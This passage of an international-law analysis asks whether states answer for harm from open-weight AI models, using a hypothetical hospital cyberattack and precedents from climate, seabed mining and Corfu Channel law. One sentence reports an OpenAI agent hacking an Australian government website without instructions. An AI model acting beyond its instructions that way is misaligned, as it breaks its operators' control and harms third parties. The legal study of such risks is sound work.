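The climate opinion helps with the question of whether a state can be responsible for harm that depends on other people's later choices. The Court said that granting licences to explore for fossil fuels could put a state in breach. Oil does this harm only when someone burns it, often a foreign buyer years later, but the Court did not treat those later decisions as excusing the state that licensed the exploration. The comparison with open-weight models only partly holds, because oil is meant to be burned and the licensing state expects it to be, whereas most people who download a model never use it to attack anything.

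The *Alabama* is a closer parallel. A private company supplied a dangerous tool, others deliberately used it to do harm far away, and Britain had to pay 15.5 million dollars because it had not taken enough care. But Britain had specific duties as a neutral country in a war and had agreed with the United States on the rules the tribunal would apply, whereas State A has made no such agreement about models.

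Opponents of extending the duty to open-weight models can argue that customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law, and governments have not made a practice of assessing software for harm abroad and notifying other countries. An analogy with smelter pollution cannot replace that practice. Opponents can also object that the duty would have no clear limit, since encryption tools, security research and chemistry textbooks all help some criminals. A government that had to assess and authorise every publication that might harm someone abroad would need something like a censorship office. A high threshold of danger would meet much of this worry, but states would have to agree on the threshold, and a court is badly placed to invent one.

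Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. The warnings also make it hard for a home state to call a danger unforeseeable, since the heads of its own companies have described it in public. Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers whose statements on how the law applies to cyber operations, including in health care, each had more than 100 signatories. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group plans to address AI too. A statement from the group on model releases would help State B's argument, but it would only be evidence of what experts think, and custom depends on what states do and accept as law.

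An international court would probably not apply the 2001 articles directly to a release of weights. It might well accept a looser duty of care based on the older principle, particularly after a serious attack. State B would then have to persuade the court to adopt each procedural requirement from environmental law separately. The court would be most likely to adopt the requirement to assess a danger beforehand.

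### When many states contribute to a harm

The International Court of Justice rejected two opposing positions on how to establish causation for climate harm. Some governments argued that because climate change has many contributors, it was impossible to prove that any one of them had caused a particular loss. Others wanted the Court to presume causation.

The Court began by saying that a state can be in breach without having caused any damage, and that causation matters only when another state asks for reparation. The claimant then has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. For climate damage this involves two steps. The first is to show that climate change produced a particular event, such as a flood, which scientists may be able to do. The second is to connect the claimant's loss to the conduct of a particular state or group of states,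 which a court has to examine case by case. The Court acknowledged that the causal link is weaker than for local pollution, but did not think this made proof impossible.

An injured state can sue one responsible state without suing the others. The state it sues is not excused from paying merely because the harm had other causes.

The Court left open how much that one state would owe. It cited its 2022 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo, which allowed either for one state to pay for everything or for each to pay a share. Columbia Law School's *State Responsibility and the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) reports an observation by two other lawyers, Paddeu and Jackson, that the Court cited only the passage about shares. If that was deliberate, it is in tension with the International Law Commission's view that a careless state owes the full loss even when others helped to cause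 it. The difference could be large for State B, because State D, where the criminals rented their servers, may have been careless too.

The climate reasoning is less helpful for rival models. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, and scientists can estimate each country's share of the total. Models of similar ability, however, are substitutes. If the criminals used State A's model, a similar model from another country contributed nothing to the attack, so State A cannot shift part of the liability to that country. State A can still argue that the criminals would have used the other model if its own had been unavailable. The Court's remarks on joint causes do not address that defence, because the unused model did not cause the harm.

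### The duty applied to the hospital attack

If the duty to prevent harm covers software, State A probably breached that duty. After the public evaluation, a properly informed observer would have seen a risk of significant harm to some institutions abroad, even though the risk to any given hospital was low. Losses of $200 million are well above the threshold for significant harm.

State A made no assessment of its own, required no permission and notified nobody. It could argue that the four days between the evaluation and the release were too few. That would be a fair answer if the evaluation had come without warning, but the duty to look for dangerous activities is continuous, and a government can tell well in advance that a leading developer on its territory is about to publish a powerful model.

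Compensation would be harder to obtain, because State B would have to show that proper care would have prevented the attack. The obvious precautions might not have done so. Postponing the release would only have delayed the criminals, and filtering the training data would have helped only a little, judging by K3.1 Pro. State B would have a stronger argument if it claimed that a careful government would have refused the release altogether. But even the 2001 articles allow a state to authorise a risky activity after assessing it and consulting others, so a court might find that State A could lawfully have approved the release by following a better procedure.

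State B's most likely success is therefore the one Argentina had in 2010, a declaration that the other state acted wrongfully. State B would have a better chance of recovering the $200 million if no comparable model was available at the time of the attack and if the evaluation had described the specific method the criminals later used.

State B would also need a court with jurisdiction over State A. Columbia Law School lists Australia, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom among the states that have accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States, China and France, where the best-known open-weight developers are based, have no acceptance in force. State B could sue one of these three there only if that state consented or a treaty between them provided for it.

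## Deep seabed mining and the sponsoring state

State B's claim under the duty to prevent harm is uncertain because the duty may not cover software and State B may find no court with jurisdiction over State A. States settled both questions by treaty for mining on the international seabed. A private company may mine there only if a state sponsors it. The sponsoring state must make the company follow the rules, and a specialised court can hear disputes about whether the state has done so. A similar treaty for open-weight models would require a home state to sponsor a release before the company published the weights.

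### How sponsorship works

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind, so no country owns the nickel, cobalt and copper there. The Convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control mining on everyone's behalf. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it has not yet allowed commercial mining.

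A company that wants a contract needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. Control here means control of the company as a business, whereas Nicaragua had to prove that the United States controlled particular operations. The Convention requires sponsorship because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Companies answer to national law, so a state has to turn the treaty's rules into national law and enforce them.

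Under Article 139, the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company mines in conformity with the Convention, and is liable for damage caused by its own failure to meet that responsibility. Article 153(4) requires the sponsor to assist the Authority by taking all measures necessary to ensure compliance. Under Annex III, article 4(4), the duty applies within the sponsor's legal system, and the sponsor is not liable for damage caused by the company's breaches if the sponsor has adopted laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

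### Why Nauru asked for an opinion

In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) to explore an area reserved for the International Seabed Authority and developing countries. Nauru lacked the money and technology to mine the seabed itself, and it had assumed it could keep its legal risk low. Tonga sponsored a similar application by Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). In 2009 both companies asked the Authority to postpone their applications.

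In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority seek a legal opinion on what a sponsor might have to pay. Nauru argued that a country that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment, while a sponsor of seabed mining could end up owing more than it owned. If the risk was that large, poor countries could not take part, although the Convention was meant to help them do so.

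The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's specific questions with three general ones about a sponsoring state's duties, its liability and the measures it must take. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), answered them unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). Nauru went ahead with the sponsorship, and NORI signed a 15-year exploration contract in July 2011.

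### What a sponsor must do

The Chamber interpreted the "responsibility to ensure" as a duty of due diligence, under which the sponsoring state must "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost" to make the company comply. It chose this standard because it thought that holding the sponsor liable for every breach by the company would be unreasonable, but that letting the sponsor rely on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to a state would also be unsatisfactory.

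As with cross-border pollution, riskier activities require more care, so a sponsor must generally take more care over exploration than over a preliminary search for minerals, and more still over commercial mining. The sponsor must also keep its measures under review, because measures that were good enough when adopted may become inadequate as science and technology advance.

The sponsoring state must have laws that make the company's obligations enforceable, along with supporting administrative measures, which might include active supervision. The laws must remain in force for as long as the company's contract and cover obligations that continue after exploration ends. They may be stricter on environmental protection than the Authority's own rules, but not weaker.

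A private agreement with the company is not enough to meet the sponsor's obligations. The Chamber pointed out that outsiders could not enforce such an agreement against the sponsor and might never see it. By the same reasoning, a government that had only a voluntary testing agreement with an AI developer would not meet those obligations.

Sponsors also have what ITLOS called direct obligations, which they owe whatever the company does:

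- **Precaution.** The Authority's regulations turned the Rio principle into a binding duty for sponsors. The Chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence, the view that the International Court of Justice later adopted in its climate opinion.
- **Best environmental practices.** The Authority's 2010 regulations on one type of mineral deposit required these, while its 2000 regulations on the metal-rich nodules that NORI wanted did not. The Chamber interpreted the older regulations in light of the newer ones, which raised the standard for Nauru.
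- **Impact assessment.** The sponsor must see that the company assesses the environmental effects of its plans, and must cooperate with the Authority in monitoring them. The Chamber thought that the customary duty recognised in *Pulp Mills* might also protect areas that belong to no state.
- **Access to compensation.** The sponsor's legal system must offer prompt and adequate compensation for pollution damage caused by companies under its jurisdiction.

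Sponsors must also assist the Authority. If a company has not shown that it can carry out an emergency order, its sponsor must make sure that the company provides a guarantee or that the Authority gets help. A sponsor can escape liability for damage from the company's own breaches by showing that it took appropriate measures to control the company. This defence does not apply when the sponsor breaks a direct obligation.

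### Sponsors of convenience

Nauru's request raised the question whether a poor sponsoring state could be held to a lower standard. The Chamber held that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to developing and developed countries. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones and obtain sponsorship there in the hope of lighter regulation. The Chamber warned that such sponsoring states "of convenience" would undermine the uniform application of the highest environmental standards.

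The equality is not complete. Under the Rio principle, states are to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so a rich sponsor may have to do more. Capability here means the scientific knowledge and technical skill available to the particular state, not its general level of development. Best environmental practices are the same for all sponsors. The Chamber added that developing countries should receive the assistance they need, including training.

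For AI, holding every country to the same standard would remove the advantage of moving a developer to one that cannot supervise it. That country would have to bring in experts or refuse to sponsor the release. The drawback, which also worried Nauru, is that the rule could confine the publication of advanced models to companies in a few rich countries unless governments with testing facilities shared them.

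### When the sponsor pays

The Chamber held that a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duty, damage occurred, and the failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove the causal link, because the Chamber would not presume it. The Chamber rejected the argument, made by some participants in the proceedings, that a sponsor should be liable without fault.

Under the Convention, a sponsoring state is liable only if there is damage. This is stricter than the general law, which Costa Rica broke merely by building its road without an assessment. A careless sponsor still breaks international law if its company does no damage, but it owes no compensation under the Convention.

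A sponsor that meets the conditions for liability is liable for the actual amount of the damage, without a cap. If two states sponsor the same company, a claimant can generally recover the whole amount from either. But the sponsor's liability is separate from the company's. If the company pays for all the damage, the sponsor owes nothing. If the company cannot pay in full, that does not by itself make the sponsor liable for the rest.

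Victims can therefore be left with losses that neither the company nor the sponsoring state covers. Suppose a mining accident causes $200 million of damage and the company can pay only $50 million. The victims lose the remaining $150 million if the sponsoring state had good laws and enforced them, or if it was careless but its carelessness did not cause the accident. States disagreed before the Chamber about whether the sponsoring state should cover such losses. The Chamber held that the Convention leaves no room for this residual liability. It also held that customary law did not impose it either, because the International Law Commission's work had not produced a rule making states liable for lawful acts.

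The Chamber suggested instead that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund for damage that neither the company nor the sponsor has to cover. It did not say how large the fund should be or who should pay into it.

Nauru got much of what it wanted. A sponsor that passes a sensible law, enforces it and meets its direct obligations does not risk bankruptcy if a company it sponsors has an accident. This protection gives sponsors a good reason to regulate, but it leaves victims with part of the risk.

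### The American route since 2025

The United States has never ratified the Convention. A 1980 statute lets its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make such mining easier. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that owns NORI and TOML, soon announced that its US subsidiary would seek permission to mine (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, says the subsidiary's applications include areas where NORI and TOML hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

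In July 2025 the Authority's Council began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. By March 2026 its technical commission had identified NORI and one other contractor as possibly non-compliant. NORI called the Council's decision unlawful and sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber on 5 June. TOML brought a parallel case. NORI wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, which was due to expire in July, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*.

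The Chamber did not suspend the inquiry, but on 18 July it ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions to NORI clearly enough for the company to answer them (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). These orders were provisional, and the Chamber has yet to decide whether the Authority treated NORI unfairly. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the orders as preserving the Authority's supervision while adding procedural safeguards, which seems right. The mining company TMC (2026) welcomed them as protecting its subsidiaries' rights.

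Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract, by five years according to the Pacific news service PINA. The extension did not clear NORI of wrongdoing, because the Authority had told the Chamber that it would handle the extension separately from the inquiry. Greenpeace International complained that companies could now use lawsuits to avoid consequences, and that may turn out to be true.

The American applications also moved forward. NOAA certified the company's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. On 30 September, the Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued because the agency had not released the relevant documents to the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected NOAA to decide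 on both the exploration licence and the commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reported that another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, had also cleared an early stage of the American process.

In 2011 the Chamber worried about companies moving from rich countries to poor ones in search of weak supervision. Although The Metals Company already had two small countries as sponsors, it turned to a large, rich one that had never joined the treaty. An equal standard for all sponsors cannot prevent this, because it binds only the treaty's parties.

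The dispute also showed that a sponsoring state's incentives can conflict with its duties. According to Greenpeace International, a sponsorship agreement revised in May 2025 requires NORI to pay Nauru if the American subsidiary mines without the Authority's approval. If so, Nauru, which is supposed to make NORI respect the international system, could profit when NORI's sister company bypasses it. A home state that earned taxes from a successful AI developer, or saw it as a strategic asset, would have a similar conflict of interest.

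Leaving the system may not free a state from responsibility. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law still requires the United States to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects before mining begins. On this view, acting outside the system concentrates responsibility on the state that grants the licence. The article prematurely describes the United States as already licensing commercial mining, but its argument does not depend on that. The argument is more persuasive for sediment drifting through the ocean than for software, because the customary duties it relies on concern the environment.

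### A sponsorship certificate for model weights

A state sponsors seabed mining by issuing a short certificate declaring that it "assumes responsibility" under the three provisions. A similar treaty for AI could require the home state to issue such a certificate before a developer publishes any model above an agreed level of danger. The table shows one possible design.

| Element | Seabed mining | Open-weight models |
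|---|---|---|
| Activity that needs a sponsor | Exploration or mining | Publishing the weights of a model above the danger threshold |
| Sponsor | State of nationality, plus any other state that controls the company or whose nationals do | Home state, plus any other state that controls the developer or whose nationals do |
| Recipient of the certificate | International Seabed Authority | A new international registry |
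| Scope | A company's contract for a particular area | One version of a model, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Minimum standard for national law | The Convention and the Authority's rules | Testing and safety rules in the treaty |

A certificate should cover only one version because further training can change a model greatly. Other governments, for example, would have learned very little about the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro from a certificate for Kimi K3.

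The registry could start with modest powers. It would check that a certificate was complete, publish it with a summary of the test results, and alert other governments, so the home state would not have to notify each one. Sites such as Hugging Face could refuse to host a covered model without a certificate. People could still share the files in other ways, but a developer that wanted customers would find it hard to avoid the main sites.

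A stronger body could decide whether each release should go ahead, as the Seabed Authority does with applications to mine. This would offer better protection against a home state that favored its own companies too much. It would also be slower and harder to negotiate, and AI developers would not wait as long as the Authority is taking to agree on rules for commercial mining. It still has none after years of talks, and Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported a further delay in July 2026.

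The certificate would mean little without a national law to enforce it. The law would have to prohibit developers from publishing a covered model without a certificate, penalise those that did, and name an authority with the power to test models and refuse certificates. The tests should measure what a model can do after someone has trained away its refusals, since criminals would use that version.

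The law should also deal with compensation. The Chamber said a sponsor's law might cover a contractor's financial viability, and for AI this could mean compulsory insurance. Foreign victims would need access to the home state's courts. Some of the developer's duties, such as keeping test records and helping investigators, would have to continue after it publishes the model.

### Where the analogy fails

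The seabed beyond national jurisdiction belongs to no state, so other countries have a right to set conditions for mining it. By contrast, a developer trains a model on its own computers, usually on some state's territory, and needs nobody else's permission to publish it. States would have to be persuaded to give up a freedom they already have. The best argument for doing so is that the risk falls on everyone, but that argument is based on the effects of publication, not on who owns the resource.

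The Convention also doesn't oblige a state to sponsor its own companies, and the Chamber treated the decision to sponsor as a separate, deliberate act. Nauru accepted its duties in exchange for a chance to share in the profits, but State A has made no such choice about the model in the hospital attack. Under the Convention, a company needs a sponsor to get a contract, but an AI developer could upload its weights without one. A treaty for AI would therefore have to oblige the home state to stop unsponsored releases, because otherwise a state could avoid all responsibility by never signing a sponsorship certificate.

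The Convention's liability rules mainly cover damage caused by the sponsored company's own breaches. In the hospital attack, criminals do the damage, and the developer may have obeyed every rule. A treaty that copied the seabed rules word for word might therefore give State B no claim. Its drafters would have to say explicitly that the sponsor's duties include protecting other countries against foreseeable misuse by third parties.

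A sponsoring state can supervise a mining company throughout its contract, and the Authority can issue emergency orders. But for published weights, nearly all supervision has to happen before the home state signs the certificate.

Finally, an AI treaty would need both China and the United States as members. China takes part in the seabed system and submitted a written statement to the Chamber in 2010, while the United States remains outside the system. An AI treaty that neither country joined would not cover many of the most capable open-weight models. If only one joined, its developers might move to the other, or threaten to.

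### The hospital attack under a sponsorship treaty

The Law of the Sea Convention does not apply to model weights, so it gives State B no claim today. Suppose both states had joined a treaty like the one described above, with express duties to guard against misuse. Suppose also that the developer could pay $50 million of the hospitals' $200 million loss.

| What happened before the release | Who is liable | Loss left with the victims |
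|---|---|---|
| State A had no law and let the developer publish without a certificate; proper care would have prevented the attack | State A, and perhaps the developer | None, if State A pays |
| State A had a sound law and enforced it, but the developer hid a dangerous test result | The developer | 150 million dollars |
| State A and the developer both did everything the treaty required | Nobody | 200 million dollars |

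The hospital attack is closest to the first row, because State A did nothing. Its breach would be much easier to prove than a breach of the general duty to prevent harm. State B would not need to persuade a court that customary law covers software, and it could easily show that a certificate was missing.

Causation would still be difficult to prove, because State A could again argue that a careful government would also have approved the release. The treaty could weaken this defence by forbidding certificates for models that score above a set limit on hacking tests. If State A's model exceeded that limit, no lawful procedure could have led to its release. State A could still argue that the criminals would have used another published model.

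Compulsory insurance might give State B an easier argument. If the developer was liable but could not pay, and State A had failed to make it buy insurance, State B could argue that this failure left the hospitals uncompensated. State B would not have to prove that State A could have prevented the attack. A court might object that the treaty covers damage from the attack and not unpaid compensation, so the drafters should address this explicitly.

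Insurance would not help in the third row, because the developer would owe nothing. Only a fund like the one the Chamber suggested would pay the hospitals in that case. Developers could contribute to it each time they received a certificate, which would spread the cost among the companies whose releases create the risk.

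## Cyberattacks launched from a state's territory

States already owe one another a general duty that might cover the hospital attack, even though they have not negotiated a sponsorship treaty for AI. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights, and many governments apply this duty to cyberattacks. The duty gives State B a fairly good basis for claims against State C, where the criminals are, and State D, where they rented servers. State B would find it much harder to use against State A, the developer's home state, because the attack never passes through State A's territory.

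### The mined strait

The duty comes from the Corfu Channel case, the first dispute between states that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided. In October 1946 British warships sailed through a strait in Albanian waters. The route seemed safe because minesweepers had cleared it in 1944 and checked it in 1945, according to an ICJ summary. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, the *Volage* hit another while towing the *Saumarez*, and forty-five men died.

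Britain could not prove who had laid the mines in Albanian waters. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the ICJ refused to presume that Albania knew about them merely because of where they were. But a state's control of its own territory makes direct proof hard for outsiders to get, so the Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence. It inferred that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania therefore had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships, and it did neither.

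The Court based these obligations on considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Lawyers have been able to apply this last duty to computers because it is not specific to ships or the sea.

### From mines to cyber operations

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on norms for cyberspace, which it called voluntary and non-binding. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology. In 2021 a later group explained that a state that becomes aware of such an act, or is notified of one in good faith, should take all reasonable and feasible steps to investigate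 and deal with it.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts in a NATO-backed project, presents the duty as binding law. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or computer infrastructure its government controls, for operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation. The experts applied these rules to attacks that are under way or imminent and rejected a general duty to prevent future ones. This limit seriously weakens a claim about model weights, because the home state's best chance to act comes before anyone has planned an attack.

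### Whether the duty is law

The people who wrote the manual do not make international law, so governments' views count for more. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online guide from a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects the positions governments had published by 2024.

| Position on a binding duty in cyberspace | Governments, with the year of the statement |
|---|---|
| It exists | France and the Netherlands (2019); the Czech Republic and Finland (2020); Estonia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway and Switzerland (2021); Sweden (2022); Costa Rica, Denmark and Ireland (2023); Austria and the African Union (2024) |
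| It does not exist, or nobody has yet shown that it does | Israel and New Zealand (2020); the United Kingdom and the United States (2021) |
| Undecided, or wants more clarity | Singapore (2021); Canada (2022) |

The main home states of open-weight developers take different positions. France calls the duty customary law. The United States has not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, although it believes that a state must take reasonable steps once notified of harmful activity coming from its territory. China declared in 2021 that no state "shall knowingly allow" the use of its territory for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. The wording is mandatory but leaves open whether China considers the rule existing law.

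The British government objects that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they already regarded it as law. Israel argues that environmental rules do not transfer easily to cyberspace, because a state can usually oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. That argument is reasonable for hackers but much weaker for the release of an advanced model, since only a few companies can train one and their governments know who they are.

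*'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) argues that the dispute over a special cyber rule is unnecessary. It holds that international law applies to new technology by default, so states already have four sets of duties: the Corfu Channel duty, the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, the duty to protect human rights, and duties under the law of armed conflict. Each requires reasonable care, but they apply under different conditions. The Corfu Channel duty concerns acts contrary to another state's rights and has no separate damage threshold. The duty to prevent cross-border harm covers only significant harm, but the activity that causes it may be lawful.

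Kenny (2023) replies with the conventional view that due diligence exists only as part of specific rules. On his reading, Albania's obligation came from the right of ships to pass peacefully through the strait, and no equivalent rule exists for cyber operations. He points out that in the genocide case against Serbia, the Court expressly declined to lay down a general law of prevention. He also knows of no state that has acted against a cyber operation because it felt legally obliged to.

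Kenny's point about practice is strong, since declarations are easy to make. His reading of Corfu Channel is less convincing, because the Court listed a state's duty over the use of its territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. His article came out in December 2023, just before the African Union published a common position that treats the duty as binding. Canada is undecided but has said that the UN consensus on voluntary norms does not rule out a binding rule.

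The duty therefore probably binds states that have publicly accepted it, but it is uncertain whether it binds the rest. State B would have a much easier argument against France than against the United States.

### What a state must know and do

A state breaches the duty only if it knew about the harmful operation or, in most supporters' view, should have known. New Zealand would require actual knowledge if the duty were binding. Norway thinks a state is more likely to be at fault for missing an attack that uses well-known, easily detected malware than for missing one that uses a sophisticated new program.

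Supporters of the duty generally agree that it does not require a government to monitor all activity on its networks. Coco and de Souza Dias add that a state need not look for threats, but must have the basic institutions needed to learn of them. The duty to prevent pollution is more demanding, since it includes a continuing obligation to find out which activities are dangerous.

Governments differ over how early the duty begins. Ireland accepts that the duty includes prevention where a state is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out a harmful operation. Coco and de Souza Dias would require action as soon as a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk of an unlawful operation, even a distant one. A public evaluation of a model could therefore trigger the duty on their view but not on Ireland's, because it identifies a dangerous ability without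 identifying anyone who plans to use it.

Once a state knows of a cyberattack launched from its territory, it must do what is feasible with its resources. Austria considers informing the injured state the minimum, while Italy sees no general obligation to share information. Switzerland would require the state to close any loopholes immediately and help to trace the attack. A state that takes all reasonable measures is not in breach if the attack succeeds anyway.

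If the state from which the attack was launched does nothing, Switzerland and Denmark would allow the injured state to take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, intended to make the other state comply. France also accepts countermeasures but rules out force as a response to a mere lack of diligence. Countermeasures could be valuable to State B because they do not require a court with jurisdiction.

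### Whether publishing weights uses the home state's territory

In the hospital attack, the company trained and uploaded the model in State A. The criminals did everything else in other countries. State B would have to argue that publishing the model was itself a use of State A's territory that violated State B's rights.

The closest worked example is CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, in which thieves leak hacking tools developed by a state's intelligence services. The authorities quickly take down the website offering the tools, but they spread, and another country's military uses them in a ransomware campaign. *Scenario 07* treats the duty as binding but concludes that a breach by the first state would be hard to establish. The leak is only a remote cause of the damage because someone else had to decide to use the tools, and by then the state no longer had sole control of them. Even a deliberate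 transfer would not make the state responsible for later attacks unless those attacks were attributable to it.

State B's case is stronger than the one in the leak scenario in one respect, because nobody stole the model and State A had four days' warning before the company published it. But the state in the leak scenario had built its tools for hacking and failed to tell software makers about the flaws those tools exploited, whereas State A only let a private company publish a general-purpose model. If the duty does not clearly cover the leak, it is unlikely to cover the release.

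The gap between publication and attack also affects causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates the question of whether harm would have occurred without the conduct from the question of whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. State B might prove that the harm would not have occurred without the conduct but fail to show that the link was direct and foreseeable enough.

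Some governments' wording is more helpful to State B. The Netherlands applies the duty to cyber activities that use "items or networks" in a state's territory, and a model trained there might count as such an item. But the activity must violate another state's right, and publishing weights does not by itself violate anyone's rights. In Corfu Channel, Albania was responsible because the mines lay in its waters and it could have warned the ships. The state where a model was trained would correspond to the country where a factory made the mines.

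Governments have begun to deal with the supply of hacking tools separately. The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States, which came out of a British and French initiative, defines proliferation as an uncontrolled spread of commercial hacking tools that greatly widens access to them. Publishing the weights of a model that can hack networks could have much the same effect. But the code is voluntary and was written for the market in hacking tools. Its existence suggests that governments do not think a state's duty regarding attacks launched from its territory already solves the problem.

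### Hosting the files afterwards

Hosting is a slightly better basis for a claim, because it continues after the upload and a government can order a site to stop. But it may place the duty on the wrong country, as it would for K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot published on a US site. If hosting counted as a use of territory, the United States would have a duty concerning K3, and China would have none on that ground once the upload was complete.

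Most people download a model for lawful purposes, so a host state that knows only that the files are available does not know of any attack. Its position would change if State B warned it that a particular account was distributing a version altered to attack hospitals. That file would be much more like malware, and a state that accepts the duty should have it removed. Removing the original model would achieve little once people had copied it.

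### Liability for the harm itself

State B could try to base its claim on the damage, to avoid the question of territory. *Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) starts from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers and which the United States attributed to North Korea. Such attacks often fall below international law's thresholds for force and for unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. Walton proposes holding the responsible state liable for serious cross-border harm, even if no rule made the attack itself wrongful. The claimant would need to show a sufficiently close causal link, which need not be physical.

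The $200 million loss is easily serious enough for Walton's proposal, but the proposal concerns state-sponsored attacks, and State A did not sponsor this one. Extending it to every harmful use of a published model would make the home state liable for what strangers do, much like an insurer. State B also could not treat the proposal as settled law, because the law of the sea tribunal declined in 2011 to find a customary rule that makes states liable for damage when they have not breached an obligation.

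The positions of Norway and Costa Rica give State B a more promising argument. In Norway's view, due diligence applies to any kind of hazardous activity that risks cross-border harm. Costa Rica applies the duty to prevent significant harm even to non-physical damage caused through information technology. These statements support extending the pollution duty to software, and under that duty State B would not have to show that the attack came from State A's territory. But two governments' statements are not enough to establish customary international law, and Norway also says there is no general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

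### The hospital attack under the territorial duty

State B must first show that the attack was contrary to its rights. Lawyers disagree about whether private criminals can violate a state's sovereignty, so CCDCOE asks whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state it was launched from had carried it out. Shutting down another country's hospitals would very probably meet that test. The Czech Republic says serious harm to medical facilities could trigger the duty.

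News came out in late September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions to do so. Tsvetelina van Benthem (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, asks whether a state would violate another's sovereignty if an AI system it used for defence did something similar without its operators' knowledge. That question about intent would be important if State A's own agencies had been running the model. For a breach of due diligence, State B only has to prove what State A knew or should have known, not that anyone there wanted to harm the hospitals.

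State C is the easiest state to hold responsible. Austria gives almost the same example, in which a criminal group encrypts a foreign ministry's files, the injured state traces the attack and notifies the country it came from, and that country refuses to investigate. Austria regards the refusal as a breach. After a credible warning, State C would have to investigate and try to stop the criminals, but it would not be in breach merely because they lived there.

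State D's duty concerns the rented servers. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, wherever the attackers are and whether or not a state is behind them. State D probably would not know what the servers were doing until State B told it. If it then left them running, State B could claim for the damage that a prompt shutdown would have prevented, but probably not for hospitals that had already gone offline. If the two states disagree about what the law requires, the dispute could escalate, and *Back to the Roots*, an article on cyber due diligence, warns that this risk is serious.

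State A would probably not be in breach. It knew the model could attack weakly defended networks, but it did not know of any planned attack, and the criminals were outside its jurisdiction. Unlike Albania, it had no hidden danger to disclose, because the evaluation was already public. State B's claim would be much stronger if State A's intelligence services had learned of the plan before the release and had neither warned the hospitals nor asked the company to wait.

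## Human rights law and companies that do harm abroad

Human rights treaties protect individuals, while the duties over pollution and over attacks launched from a state's territory protect other states. The patients in State B's hospitals might therefore have their own claims against State A. Human rights lawyers call the country where a company is based the "home state" and the country where it operates the "host state", which is often a poorer country with a foreign-owned mine or factory. They disagree about whether the home state must control what the company does in the host state.

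### Whether home states must regulate

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles, drafted by the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie, give states a duty to protect people against abuses by companies within their territory or jurisdiction. Ruggie wrote that human rights law does "not generally" require home states to regulate companies' activities in other countries. Home states may do so if they have a recognised legal basis, such as the company being based there, and they should make clear that they expect companies to respect human rights wherever they operate.

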